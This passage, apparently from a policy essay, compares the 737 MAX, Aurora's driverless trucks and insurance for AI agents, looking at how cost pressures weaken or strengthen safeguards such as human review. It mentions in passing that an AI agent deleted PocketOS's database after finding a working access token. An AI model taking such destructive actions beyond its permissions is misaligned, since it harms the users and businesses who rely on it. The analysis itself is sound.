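| The Level B goal affected how Boeing described MCAS | Meeting records from 2013 | Documented |
| That description led the FAA to examine MCAS less closely | Findings of two later official reviews | Inferred, with good support |
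| The Level B goal led Boeing to rely on one sensor | No direct record | Inferred, weakly |
| Simulator training would have prevented the crashes | The slow reaction in the 2012 test | Inferred |

In 2015, the FAA group responsible for training thought that six systems on the MAX might require more training, but MCAS was not one of them. Even if pilots had taken a simulator course built around those six systems, it might not have included an MCAS failure.

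### Other causes and Boeing's reply

Rivalry with Airbus explains why Boeing modified an old design in a hurry, and Boeing would have done so whatever airlines thought about training. Leverkuhn had countdown clocks installed in the room where the programme's managers met. The FAA had also handed much of the checking to Boeing, including 79 of the 91 certification plans by November 2016. In a survey Boeing ran that month, 39% of its employees who acted for the FAA said they had experienced undue influence.

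Some of the failures may have had little to do with money. Teal approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. The sensor on the Lion Air plane was wrong by 21 degrees, although a repair company had tested and approved it. The committee rejects any single explanation. The training goal is a good explanation of why pilots knew nothing about MCAS, but a much weaker one of why MCAS was dangerous.

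Boeing denies having hidden MCAS. In a letter of September 2020, it told the committee that its employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had described it as new. The committee accepts that the FAA knew MCAS existed, but objects to how Boeing presented it. It also says it can't tell whether Boeing left MCAS out of the manuals to deceive or through poor judgement.

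Leverkuhn and Teal defended the training goal on safety grounds. If the two models handle alike, a pilot who flies both in one day doesn't have to keep remembering which one they're flying. That's a sensible reason to make the planes similar, but it doesn't justify leaving a difference out of the manual. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about pilots' reactions were wrong, and in January 2020 it recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

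Some airlines considered giving pilots more training than the FAA required. In June 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot told one of them that simulator sessions would be "quite burdensome to your operation", and it dropped the idea. The airline's name is redacted in the published emails, but it was probably Lion Air, because he complained to a colleague that week that Lion Air might need a simulator. In December he boasted of talking another foreign airline out of extra training and of how much money he saved Boeing. Boeing had promised a plane that needed little training, as some airlines had asked, and then discouraged others from being more careful. Presumably it feared that if one airline added training, regulators and other customers might want it too.

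### A driverless truck with someone in the driver's seat

Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a human driver in spring 2025. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) dates the launch to April 27, and Trucking Dive dates the regular service, with Uber Freight and Hirschbach Motor Lines as partners, to May 1. According to Axios, an observer rode in the back of the cab when a trip might run into bad weather, which the software couldn't yet handle. If it did, the truck would pull over by itself, and the observer could then drive it the rest of the way. So at this stage the observer was there mainly to get the freight delivered on time.

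On May 16 Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, announced that the observer would move to the driver's seat. PACCAR, which makes Peterbilt trucks, had asked for this "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform", according to the statement printed in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. Aurora insisted that the truck was safe with no one in that seat but agreed to the request out of respect for a long-time partner.

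It's unclear how much safety the observer added. Aurora's *updating our driverless operations* says that the observer "will not operate the vehicle", while Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) says that the observer could intervene if necessary. Both could be true if Aurora told observers to touch the controls only in an emergency. But an observer who has had nothing to do for hours may react slowly, just as people who approve an AI agent's requests all day tend to stop reading them.

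PACCAR may have had reasons beyond the prototype parts. Axios reports that two days before the announcement, the short-seller Bleecker Street Research suggested that the two companies disagreed about when to launch without a driver. Short-sellers profit when a company's share price falls, so the claim warrants some caution. But the photos Aurora supplied to mark the launch show the Peterbilt logo removed or covered, which would fit with PACCAR not wanting its name on the first driverless trips. A bad crash could have hurt PACCAR's sales of ordinary trucks, and it had less to gain from an early launch than Aurora did.

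Aurora owned and operated the trucks at the time, so it presumably paid the observers. Urmson attributed the request to PACCAR alone, and neither Uber Freight nor Hirschbach is on record as asking for an observer or objecting to one. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Hirschbach has since agreed to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's system. The agreement shows that Hirschbach wants the trucks, but it is weak evidence of how much the company would pay for safety. Once Hirschbach owns them, any observer's wages will probably come out of its own savings.

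### When the observers were due to leave

Aurora's trucks still carried observers in early 2026, when the company added a route of about 1,000 miles. At 60 miles an hour the trip takes about 17 hours, and a human driver may drive for only 11 before a long rest. In Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane*, Aurora said this limit did not apply to observers because they don't drive. A truck with an observer can therefore deliver faster than an ordinary one, but it saves little or nothing on wages.

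Aurora planned to start running trucks made by International with nobody in the cab in the second quarter of 2026. It launched the trucks in July, with cheaper hardware designed to last a million miles (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). The launch makes it likely that they run with nobody in the cab but doesn't prove it, because Aurora had also called trucks with an observer on board "driverless".

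Aurora justified doing without a person as it had in 2025, by saying that its software handles all the driving. The change of truck mattered more, because PACCAR had objected to parts in its own vehicles, and Aurora could avoid that objection without answering it by using another manufacturer's trucks. Aurora may have had other reasons for switching, such as cost or not wanting to depend on one supplier.

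Production of driverless trucks is growing quickly. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Roush, which fits Aurora's system to the trucks, aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that Volvo and its partners have also launched a service in Texas.

### The safety case and the crash record

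Before running without a driver, these companies write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use. Aurora described its own as covering nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests. Its competitor Kodiak said in September 2026 that its long-haul safety case was 93% complete and that it still expected to start by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). These figures show that the companies did a lot of work but reveal little about the remaining risk. The last 7% could be paperwork or the hardest problem, and a company that has announced a launch date has a reason to assume the remaining work is easy.

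Crash data are also limited. By January 2026 Aurora had driven 250,000 miles autonomously and reported no collisions attributable to its system. In an example that US trucking regulators published for fleet managers, trucks crash once every 300,000 miles. Even a fleet with that rather poor record would have about a 43% chance of covering 250,000 miles without a crash. Aurora's count also excludes any collisions the company blames on others, and an observer was present for many of the miles.

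Paxton puts Aurora's total at 440,000 miles by June 2026. Ordinary large trucks have 1.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident of doing no worse, Aurora would need to drive about 230 million miles without a fatal crash. A thousand trucks driving 60,000 miles a year each would take almost four years to do that, and software changes during that time would make the earlier miles less informative. Companies will therefore have to decide whether to remove the observer long before they have enough crash data to know whether that is safe.

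### Who saw the risk, who would pay and who could stop it

| | 737 MAX | Aurora's trucks in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could see the risk | Boeing in part; airlines and pilots hardly at all | Aurora for the software, PACCAR for the vehicle |
| Who would pay for a failure | Passengers and crew, then Boeing and the airlines | Other road users, then Aurora and perhaps PACCAR |
| Who could stop or limit it | The FAA and other regulators; each airline for its own planes | Aurora, PACCAR and public authorities |

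PACCAR knew its own prototype parts, an advantage the airlines lacked. An airline couldn't find the weakness in MCAS by reading the manual, and probably wouldn't have found it in a few months of ordinary flights. The manual that Lion Air received in August 2018 still described a working alert for disagreement between the two sensors, although Boeing had known for a year that the alert didn't work on most of its MAX planes. This is another case of hidden quality, but here some of the engineers who understood parts of MCAS worked for the seller.

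Boeing put the cost of the crashes at $19 billion, according to a January 2020 news report cited by the committee. Even a 3% chance of losing that much would have been worse than paying Southwest $400 million. Boeing's managers presumably thought the chance was far smaller, if they considered it at all. Making a company bear the cost of its failures works only if its decision-makers know roughly how likely those failures are.

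PACCAR's caution also cost it little. It asked for a safeguard that Aurora probably paid for, just as Southwest had arranged to be compensated if its pilots needed more training. Each company pushed for the outcome that suited its own finances, so the cases don't show that truck manufacturers are more responsible than airlines. If PACCAR had paid the observers' wages, it might have trusted its prototype parts sooner.

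Public authorities could overrule all of these companies, but they acted late on the MAX and are still working out the rules for driverless trucks. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. In August 2026 California issued its first permits to test autonomous trucks, to Aurora and Kodiak, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Because the union represents drivers, it has reasons besides safety to want a person in the cab, and a win in court could slow deployment even if the trucks are safe.

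Two cases can't show how often buyers weaken safeguards or business partners strengthen them. The crashes made the MAX famous and led to the release of the emails. Other manufacturers may have made similar promises about training without causing harm, in which case investigators would have had no reason to read their emails. Aurora's reversal attracted attention because it came soon after a celebrated launch. There's also no evidence that the observer prevented any accidents, so PACCAR's request may have been wise or a waste of Aurora's money.

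### How far the cases resemble AI agents

The 737 MAX is not a close match for an AI agent that replaces labour, because it needed as many pilots as the plane before it, MCAS followed fixed rules, and the training would have been an occasional cost rather than a daily one. The two are similar in how the vendor can make the product cheap to adopt. Suppose an agent vendor promises the retailer that its clerks will need no retraining. If an update then lets the agent issue larger refunds and retry the ones that fail, the vendor has a reason to call it a minor improvement, and the clerks won't know what to look for. The retailer never asked the vendor to hide anything, but by buying on the promise of no retraining, it made disclosing the change expensive for the vendor.

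The driverless truck is a much closer comparison. An observer in every truck brings back most of the wages that the truck was supposed to save, and so does a clerk who checks every refund for the retailer. Both buyers will want to remove the person as soon as they can, and a clean record over a few hundred thousand miles or a few thousand refunds is a tempting reason to do it. Refunds come quickly and cost little when they go wrong, so the retailer can learn about ordinary errors much sooner than Aurora can learn about fatal crashes, but it will learn about rare disasters just as slowly.

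An agent vendor may not have a partner like PACCAR. Aurora needed a manufacturer's truck, and the manufacturer's logo would normally be on the front if it crashed. The company that supplies the model behind a refund agent can also set conditions, but the retailer's customers may never learn its name, so it has less reputation at stake in any one deployment. The agent vendor may also find it easier to switch models than Aurora found it to switch trucks, so a cautious model provider could lose the business to one with looser conditions.

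## Insurance for AI agents and its effect on safety

An agent vendor may have no partner like PACCAR to insist on a safeguard, but an insurer can also lose money when an agent fails. A liability insurer collects a premium and pays the claims of people its customer has harmed, up to a limit. It therefore wants its customers to be careful, but they have less reason to be once they are insured, because the insurer pays for much of the harm they cause.

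### How insurance changes the value of a safeguard

The refund agent in the earlier example gets 1% of refunds wrong, at a loss of $400 each, and a clerk catches 80% of the errors for $2 per refund. If the retailer has to pay for the whole loss, review saves it $3.20 per refund, so it keeps the clerk. If it buys insurance that pays 90% of every loss, each error costs it only $40 and review saves it $0.32 per refund, so it drops the clerk. This is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will pay for the loss.

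The insurer can restore the retailer's incentive to review refunds by basing premiums on safeguards. It expects to pay out $3.60 per refund without review and $0.72 with it. If it takes the $2.88 difference off the premium of any retailer that keeps the clerk, review is again worth $3.20 per refund to the retailer, as it was before the retailer bought insurance. At 10,000 refunds a month, the retailer would pay clerks $20,000 and save $28,800 on its premium.

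A deductible, which leaves the first part of each claim with the policyholder, also helps preserve caution. With a $1,000 deductible, the retailer would pay for every $400 error itself, and insurance would weaken its caution only about larger losses. But if a thousand customers sue together, the insurer may treat their losses as a single claim, so the deductible would apply only once and do little to keep the retailer cautious.

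An insurer can also make a safeguard a condition of cover, for instance by paying a retailer's claim only if a person approved every refund over $100. The insurer needs to know whether the retailer is using the safeguard, but not exactly what the safeguard is worth. A clerk who approves a refund every few seconds might meet the condition without properly checking the refunds.

An insurer's inspections and advice can help a buyer that wants to be careful but doesn't know how. A buyer sees only its own agents' failures, while an insurer may see failures at hundreds of companies. If many data leaks come from agents with access to old customer records, the insurer can advise every policyholder to remove that access.

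Finally, an insurer can refuse the risk by turning the retailer away or by adding an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy. The retailer then bears its full liability again and has the same reason to keep the clerk as it had without insurance. If a single claim could bankrupt the retailer, it may not deploy the agent at all.

Insurance doesn't make the retailer care about harm it would never have had to pay for. The insurer doesn't pay for losses that customers absorb without making a claim, so it has no reason to reward the retailer for preventing them.

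### Limits and losses that arrive together

Insurance could do more about disasters, because an insurer usually has far more to lose than a small buyer. The retailer in the earlier example could lose at most $5 million, so it valued review at only $0.72 per refund, even though each refund carried a one-in-ten-million chance of a $50 million loss. If the retailer had a $25 million policy with a premium that depended on review, the insurer's savings would add $2.00 to that value, and the retailer would keep the clerk. A $5 million policy would add only $0.40, which isn't enough.

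The retailer has little reason to buy the larger policy, because most of any payout would go to people the retailer could not have compensated itself. Someone else, such as a regulator or a large customer, would probably have to require the policy.

Insurers have their own reason to keep limits low, because one fault in an AI system can lead to many claims. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes a whole production run of defective goods, resulting in thousands of identical claims rather than one. The potential losses are larger when many companies use the same model. According to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments.

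Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year and will rarely have more than 20. If all the losses would come from a single fault in a model the retailers share, it may have no claims for decades and then 1,000 in one week. The average annual loss is $10 million in both cases, but in the second the insurer must be able to pay $1 billion at once.

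Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses of this kind for now, including those from failures at a model provider. That's sensible for the insurers, but it leaves the retailer with the losses it can do least to prevent. It also gives these insurers no financial stake in how careful the model provider is.

For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops. They warn that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers then withdrew cover, as they did with terrorism cover after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, notes that this is a scenario, not a forecast. A government backstop could create its own moral hazard if companies and insurers got it without paying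 for the risk or accepting safety conditions.

### What ordinary policies have stopped covering

Most insurance for AI agents is accidental, because it comes from policies that were written before agents existed and neither explicitly include nor exclude them. Insurers call this silent cover. Rosanes, citing the study by Trout and colleagues, reports that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be in such policies. Silent cover is close to the worst case for moral hazard. For example, a retailer that replaces its clerks with an agent may pay the same premium as before, because the insurer hasn't asked about agents.

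In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO) introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which protect a business when its work injures someone or damages property. ISO, part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording that many insurers use, so the exclusions gave American insurers a simple way to end silent cover in these policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) prints Verisk's descriptions of the three main forms.

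| Form | Policy it changes | Cover it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes libel and invasion of privacy. Completed operations means work a business has already finished, such as a roof that leaks a year after the builder left.

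The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". This definition, printed in full in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, would include the language models behind most agents. The exclusions' phrase "arising out of" is also broad. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, points out that a contractor who used AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim on the whole job.

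The forms may change less for the retailer than their breadth suggests, because a wrongly refused refund is a financial loss, which general liability policies mostly don't cover anyway. The broadest form would matter if the agent told a customer to mix two cleaning products that together give off poisonous gas, or if it falsely told a bank that a customer had committed fraud.

Insurers have prepared to use the forms widely. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. Each record means that an insurer may use an exclusion in a state, so the count doesn't measure how many policies contain one. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that the rise in filings probably meant insurers would go on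 to adopt the exclusions.

Some insurers have gone much further. Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity", which could include a supplier's agent as well as the customer's own. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, report that Berkley has added such exclusions to its policies for directors and officers, for professional mistakes, and for people who manage benefit plans. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* finds that cyber policies remain the most stable source of cover, though they weren't designed to pay for harm from an AI system's own output.

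A blanket exclusion gives the retailer a reason to be careful, because the retailer now bears the losses its insurer used to pay. But no particular safeguard improves its cover. A retailer that checks every refund loses the same cover as one that checks none, and the only sure way to keep that cover is to stop using AI.

*Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026) describes narrower exclusions for "autonomous decision-making systems". A company might avoid such an exclusion by having a person approve each decision, and a cursory approval could be enough. Jeziorski is a broker who advises readers to buy AI cover, so he has some interest in making the exclusions sound alarming.

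An exclusion can't make a buyer more careful if the buyer doesn't know about it. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that most brokers' clients haven't checked their cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, makes much the same point in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). Fenwick adds that insurers sometimes narrow cover by changing definitions, without adding anything labelled an AI exclusion. Buyers who notice may be able to negotiate. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) says that an insurer is more likely to give way to an important customer, so small companies will probably be left with more of the exclusions.

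### What specialist insurers offer

Several companies now sell policies that explicitly cover AI failures. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* offers up to $25 million per company and $5 million per model, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. In one of its examples, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that the retailer doesn't have, customers bring a class action, and Armilla pays the settlement and legal costs above the deductible. The policy mainly covers claims by third parties, so the retailer would probably still bear the loss if its agent overpaid customers.

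Armilla's underwriters price each policy from a technical review of the system. In principle, this lets them charge less for systems with better safeguards, which would restore the value of the clerk. But Armilla doesn't publish its price schedule, so outsiders can't tell how much of a discount, if any, a buyer gets for human review. If the retailer runs its refunds on a single model, the $5 million limit per model applies rather than the headline $25 million, leaving most of a $50 million leak uncovered.

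HSB, owned by the reinsurer Munich Re, launched an AI liability policy for small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026. HSB designed it to fill the gap left by the ISO exclusions, so it pays for injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. One of HSB's examples is a cleaning robot that collides with a customer. Jones reports in *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses* that HSB's partner insurers can approve limits of up to $100,000 on their own authority. At that size, an insurer could hardly afford to have an engineer review each customer's agent, so inspection is more likely for large buyers than for small ones.

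Another newcomer, Testudo, took the opposite approach to inspection from Armilla. In 2025 Big "I", an association of insurance agents, described Testudo's planned policy as free of "invasive, time-consuming audits". That will appeal to many buyers, who would rather not pay for an audit or hear its results. If insurers compete on convenience, they may drop the inspections and conditions that would have made their customers safer. Testudo offered to monitor AI lawsuits instead, which could help it choose customers but wouldn't show whether a retailer's clerks were paying attention.

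Harbor, a San Francisco startup that raised $10 million in 2026, proposes the most hands-on model. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor would then lose money if it blocked too little, but it would also lose customers if it blocked too much. The model is still a plan, and it would give a young company extensive access to its customers' systems.

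Insurers have little claims experience on which to base prices for any of these policies. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks agents can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's. They recommend that insurers test agents directly and use the scores in pricing. According to the Pedowitz Group, a marketing consultancy, a founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) similarly argues that simulated attacks can produce an estimate of losses before any real ones occur. Such testing may work reasonably well for frequent errors, but insurers still have to guess how often rare disasters happen.

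### The AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC has built its business on such tests. Its standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* breaks these down into 130 controls. Half are mandatory, and the rest depend on what the agent does. Its author, Limebear, works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds an AIUC-1 certificate.

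Certification takes four to eight weeks. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), from the first auditing firm to gain AIUC's approval, describes the steps:

1. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards.
2. AIUC helps the vendor fix them.
3. AIUC attacks the working agent with simulated threats, such as hidden instructions, and looks for data leaks, invented answers and unsafe use of tools.
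4. An outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns every year. These checks are much more thorough than a questionnaire, and the annual audit should lead at least some vendors to improve their agents in order to pass.

According to the newsletter Why You Should Join, AIUC sells testing and insurance as a bundle, with cover of up to $50 million, to AI startups that want large companies as customers. The startup pays for the bundle and shows the certificate and the policy to a buyer's security and legal teams. The coding platform Lovable earned the certificate in August 2026 to win over procurement teams (Stan, 2026, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*).

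In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser questions the certification because the vendor decides which agent to certify and chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC also writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this arrangement with the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

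AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly, so it has a reason to test strictly. But the Pedowitz Group explains that AIUC isn't the insurer, which weakens that reply. Insurers at Lloyd's pay the claims from their own funds. AIUC would still suffer if those insurers lost money and stopped working with it, but that could take years, and it earns fees from each new certificate now.

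In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs the SOC 2 security audit, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The partnership partly addresses Zeltser's criticism that AIUC-1 rested on AIUC's own authority, but it doesn't change who pays for the certificate.

Buyers also need to know what the certificate applies to. Zeltser recommends asking which tools, model versions and data the audit covered. If a vendor certified a refund agent with a $100 limit, and the retailer then raised the limit to $1,000 and connected the agent to its customer database, the certificate would provide little information about the modified agent.

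### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs was the first company to have an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. It reports that its voice agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, which it took as confirmation that they were robust, but it doesn't say how many tests they failed. Even if the agents passed every test and the tests resembled a random sample of real conversations, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,900, or about five failures in 10,000 conversations a month. The tests were deliberately difficult, so ordinary callers might cause fewer failures.

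The clearest case of insurance-related testing changing a working agent comes from one of its customers, the Italian property website Immobiliare.it. The company had built an agent on the ElevenLabs platform to answer enquiries around the clock, and certified it in four weeks. ElevenLabs says the process made the agent safer through testing and "agent hardening", with help from its engineers. Limebear says configuring the tests took less than two hours of engineering time.

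That suggests a real improvement for little work by the customer. However, both accounts come from the vendor, and neither describes what the engineers changed or gives the agent's failure rate before and after. The short setup time may mean that customers get most of the protection by default, since ElevenLabs says its platform already meets up to 75% of the requirements, or it may mean that the certificate's requirements for this customer were light.

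ElevenLabs is more specific about another benefit, saying that certification helps customers move from pilots to full deployment. Armilla's website quotes a customer who says its insured warranty sped up talks with large companies. Both claims are about how many agents companies deploy, and would be just as true if the agents were no safer than before.

Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which about 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed AI projects because of possible errors, and more than 90% wanted insurance designed for AI. If fear of losses was holding their companies back, insurance will remove part of the reason for waiting. If certification halved an agent's failure rate but the accompanying insurance persuaded three times as many companies to deploy the agent, total failures would rise by half. Society might still gain from the useful work the agents do.

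The claim that exclusions and premiums affect how safely companies deploy agents still rests mostly on prediction. Fenwick, Jeziorski, and Dubose and Van Houten all tell companies how to respond to exclusions, but none describes a company that restricted an agent because it had lost cover. Francis-Pike and colleagues report that underwriters have begun to ask for evidence of staff training and human review, which is a necessary first step. They also say that companies with strong controls are likely to get better terms, but they give no examples of companies that have.

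The spread of exclusions could provide a good test of whether insurance affects how cautiously companies deploy AI agents. Insurers adopted the ISO forms at different times in different states, so researchers could compare similar companies whose policies did and didn't change at a given renewal. If only the companies that lost cover added human approval or narrowed their agents' permissions, the exclusion would be the likely cause. The researchers would also have to find out which companies knew their policies had changed.

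### Cyber insurance and multi-factor login

Cyber insurance has been through a similar change. Lyons recalls that about twenty years ago insurers discovered they were paying for hacking losses under ordinary policies, which they had not priced in, and responded with exclusions and a separate cyber product. Around 2020 and 2021, after heavy losses from ransomware attacks, many cyber insurers began to demand multi-factor login (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) as a condition of cover. Some companies surely adopted it to get or keep a policy.

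It's harder to show that insurance made companies safer overall. Imagine 100 companies, half of them careful, with a 2% chance of an attack each year, and half careless, with a 6% chance. An insurer that covers them all can expect claims from 4% of its customers each year. If the insurer then requires multi-factor login, and drops the careless companies because only the careful ones have it, its claims rate falls to 2% even though no company has changed its security. The careless companies are as likely to be attacked as before, and now they have no insurance to compensate their customers.

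A convincing study would therefore have to follow companies that added the login because of the requirement, and compare their later attacks with those of similar companies that didn't. It would also have to check which accounts the login protects, not just whether the company ticked the box on the form, because a company can protect its email and still leave an old administrator account open.

Josephine Wolff and Daniel Schwarcz, two scholars who study cyber insurance, are sceptical that insurers have done much to improve security. One problem is that insurers don't learn enough from attacks. Lawyers often keep investigators' findings confidential to prevent their use in court, so the insurer may never find out which safeguard failed. Trout and colleagues want insurers to require a structured technical report before they settle any major AI claim. Buyers' lawyers will probably resist this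 because the report could be used in court.

Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project as a more hopeful precedent. The project pooled insurers' data on medical malpractice and used it to improve practice, and they credit it with helping to reduce deaths sharply while making insurance easier to get. The data was useful because it showed how accidents happened, regardless of what each doctor paid in premiums. But medical procedures change slowly enough for lessons from old claims to remain useful, while a vendor may replace the model behind an agent several times before a single lawsuit ends.

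Cyber safeguards may not carry over well to agents. According to Hinton, Kenneally says standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. She sells an alternative, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but the general point is plausible. Multi-factor login, for example, stops an outsider who has stolen a password, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was already inside and had found a working access token.

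### Truck premiums and safety equipment

Fleet executives rank lower premiums as their top reason to buy safety equipment, and in theory their insurers could easily afford to offer them. In the regulator's example of 20 trucks with cameras, the insurer presumably saves about $12,500 per truck each year. A discount of a tenth of that would be more than twice the yearly cost of the cameras. The example's assumptions are generous, but even a much smaller saving would leave room for a discount.

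An insurer can't easily tell from a fleet's crash record whether its cameras are working. A fleet that averages four crashes a year will have two or fewer in about 24% of years by chance, so two crashes in the first year with cameras are only weak evidence that the cameras work. For a fleet that averages one crash a year, a year without any is even weaker evidence. Premiums may therefore be slow to fall, while the fleet has to pay for the cameras now.

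An insurer could give the discount as soon as the fleet installs the equipment. It would then need good evidence from elsewhere that the equipment works, and estimates for automatic braking vary widely. The insurer would also need to know that the fleet uses the equipment. A camera whose footage no manager watches may qualify for the same discount as one that a manager uses to coach drivers every week.

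Premiums can also rise while fleets become safer, because an insurer's costs depend on the size of claims as well as their number. If crashes fall by 10% and the average payout rises by 30%, total costs go up by 17%. Large jury verdicts can have this effect, and insurers may raise everyone's premium in case they have to pay the next one. A manager who has just paid for automatic brakes and then gets a higher bill may conclude that the investment failed, even though the bill might have been higher without them.

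Buyers of AI agents could easily have the same experience. If courts start awarding higher damages for harm caused by AI, or one widely used model fails badly, premiums will rise for careful and careless companies alike. The retailer would need the insurer to list its discount separately, such as $2.88 per refund for human review, to see that its precautions still saved it money.

### Car insurance discounts for automated driving

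Some car insurers charge less for the miles that software drives. The discount could reward safety if the software crashes less often than the driver would have. But it also rewards people for using more automation, even when that does not make driving safer.

Suppose human drivers have one crash per million miles on motorways and three in cities, and drive the same distance on each, so their average is two. If they use driving software only on motorways, and it does exactly as well there as they would, its record is one crash per million miles. That is half the human average, so an insurer that compares the two figures might offer a 50% discount even though the software has prevented no crashes. To save more money, drivers might also use the software in cities, where it could be worse than they are.

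To separate the effects, the insurer would have to compare the software with human drivers on the same roads, at the same times of day and in similar cars. It would also have to count crashes that happen just after the software hands back control. Otherwise, a system that hands back control at the most dangerous moment would look safer than one that keeps driving. A car with automatic emergency braking and an attentive driver might be safer than either, but a discount based only on miles driven by software wouldn't apply to it.

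Companies divide work between people and agents in much the same way. The retailer gives its agent the simple refunds and sends disputed ones to a clerk, so the agent's error rate will look better than the clerk's even if the agent is worse at every kind of refund. If an insurer then rewarded the retailer for automating a larger share of refunds, the retailer would have a financial reason to give the agent the disputed ones too.

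*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes that insurers measure how independently an agent operates and how persistently it pursues its goals, and charge more for highly autonomous agents in sensitive work unless the company adds safeguards. A retailer that replaced its refund clerk with such an agent would then pay a higher premium. The method is untested, and it could overcharge a company whose agent is more reliable than its staff. An insurer could limit both overcharging and undercharging by giving the same sample of refund requests to the agent and to a clerk, and basing the premium on the difference in losses.

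## Safety requirements in purchasing contracts

An insurer can reward a buyer for using a safeguard only after someone has built it. A buyer can require the seller to build it as a condition of the sale. The US government did this with air bags in the 1980s, when no American carmaker was selling them.

### Air bags in government cars

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys cars for federal agencies, ordered 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver air bags for the 1985 model year and another 1,500 for 1987. The Defense Department bought 300 more, according to *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989* (Roberts, 1989).

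The consumer advocate Ralph Nader claimed some of the credit, and recalls persuading Gerald Carmen, then head of GSA, at a meeting in 1982. Nader was campaigning for air bags and may have overstated his part. His *Government Could Become Nation's Shrewdest Consumer* also quotes a speech in which Carmen said GSA should use its buying power to improve safety for the whole country, so Carmen may not have needed much persuading.

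Only Ford bid. It had a head start, as Ford's technical paper *Supplemental Driver Airbag System* traces several key parts of the Tempo's system to a 1981 experimental programme. But General Motors had sold about 10,000 cars with air bags in the mid-1970s, so it could presumably have met the order too. According to Nader, GM opposed GSA's specification. Carmakers were fighting a federal rule that might have forced them to put air bags in every car, and supplying 5,000 air bags would have weakened GM's case against the rule.

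GSA paid nothing extra for the air bags because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) covered the added cost. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), a review by Congress's auditors, puts that cost at about $1,050 per car, or $5.25 million for the first 5,000 cars. Nader thought that mass production would bring it below $300 per car, even with air bags for the whole front seat. A private fleet therefore had a good reason to wait for others to buy first.

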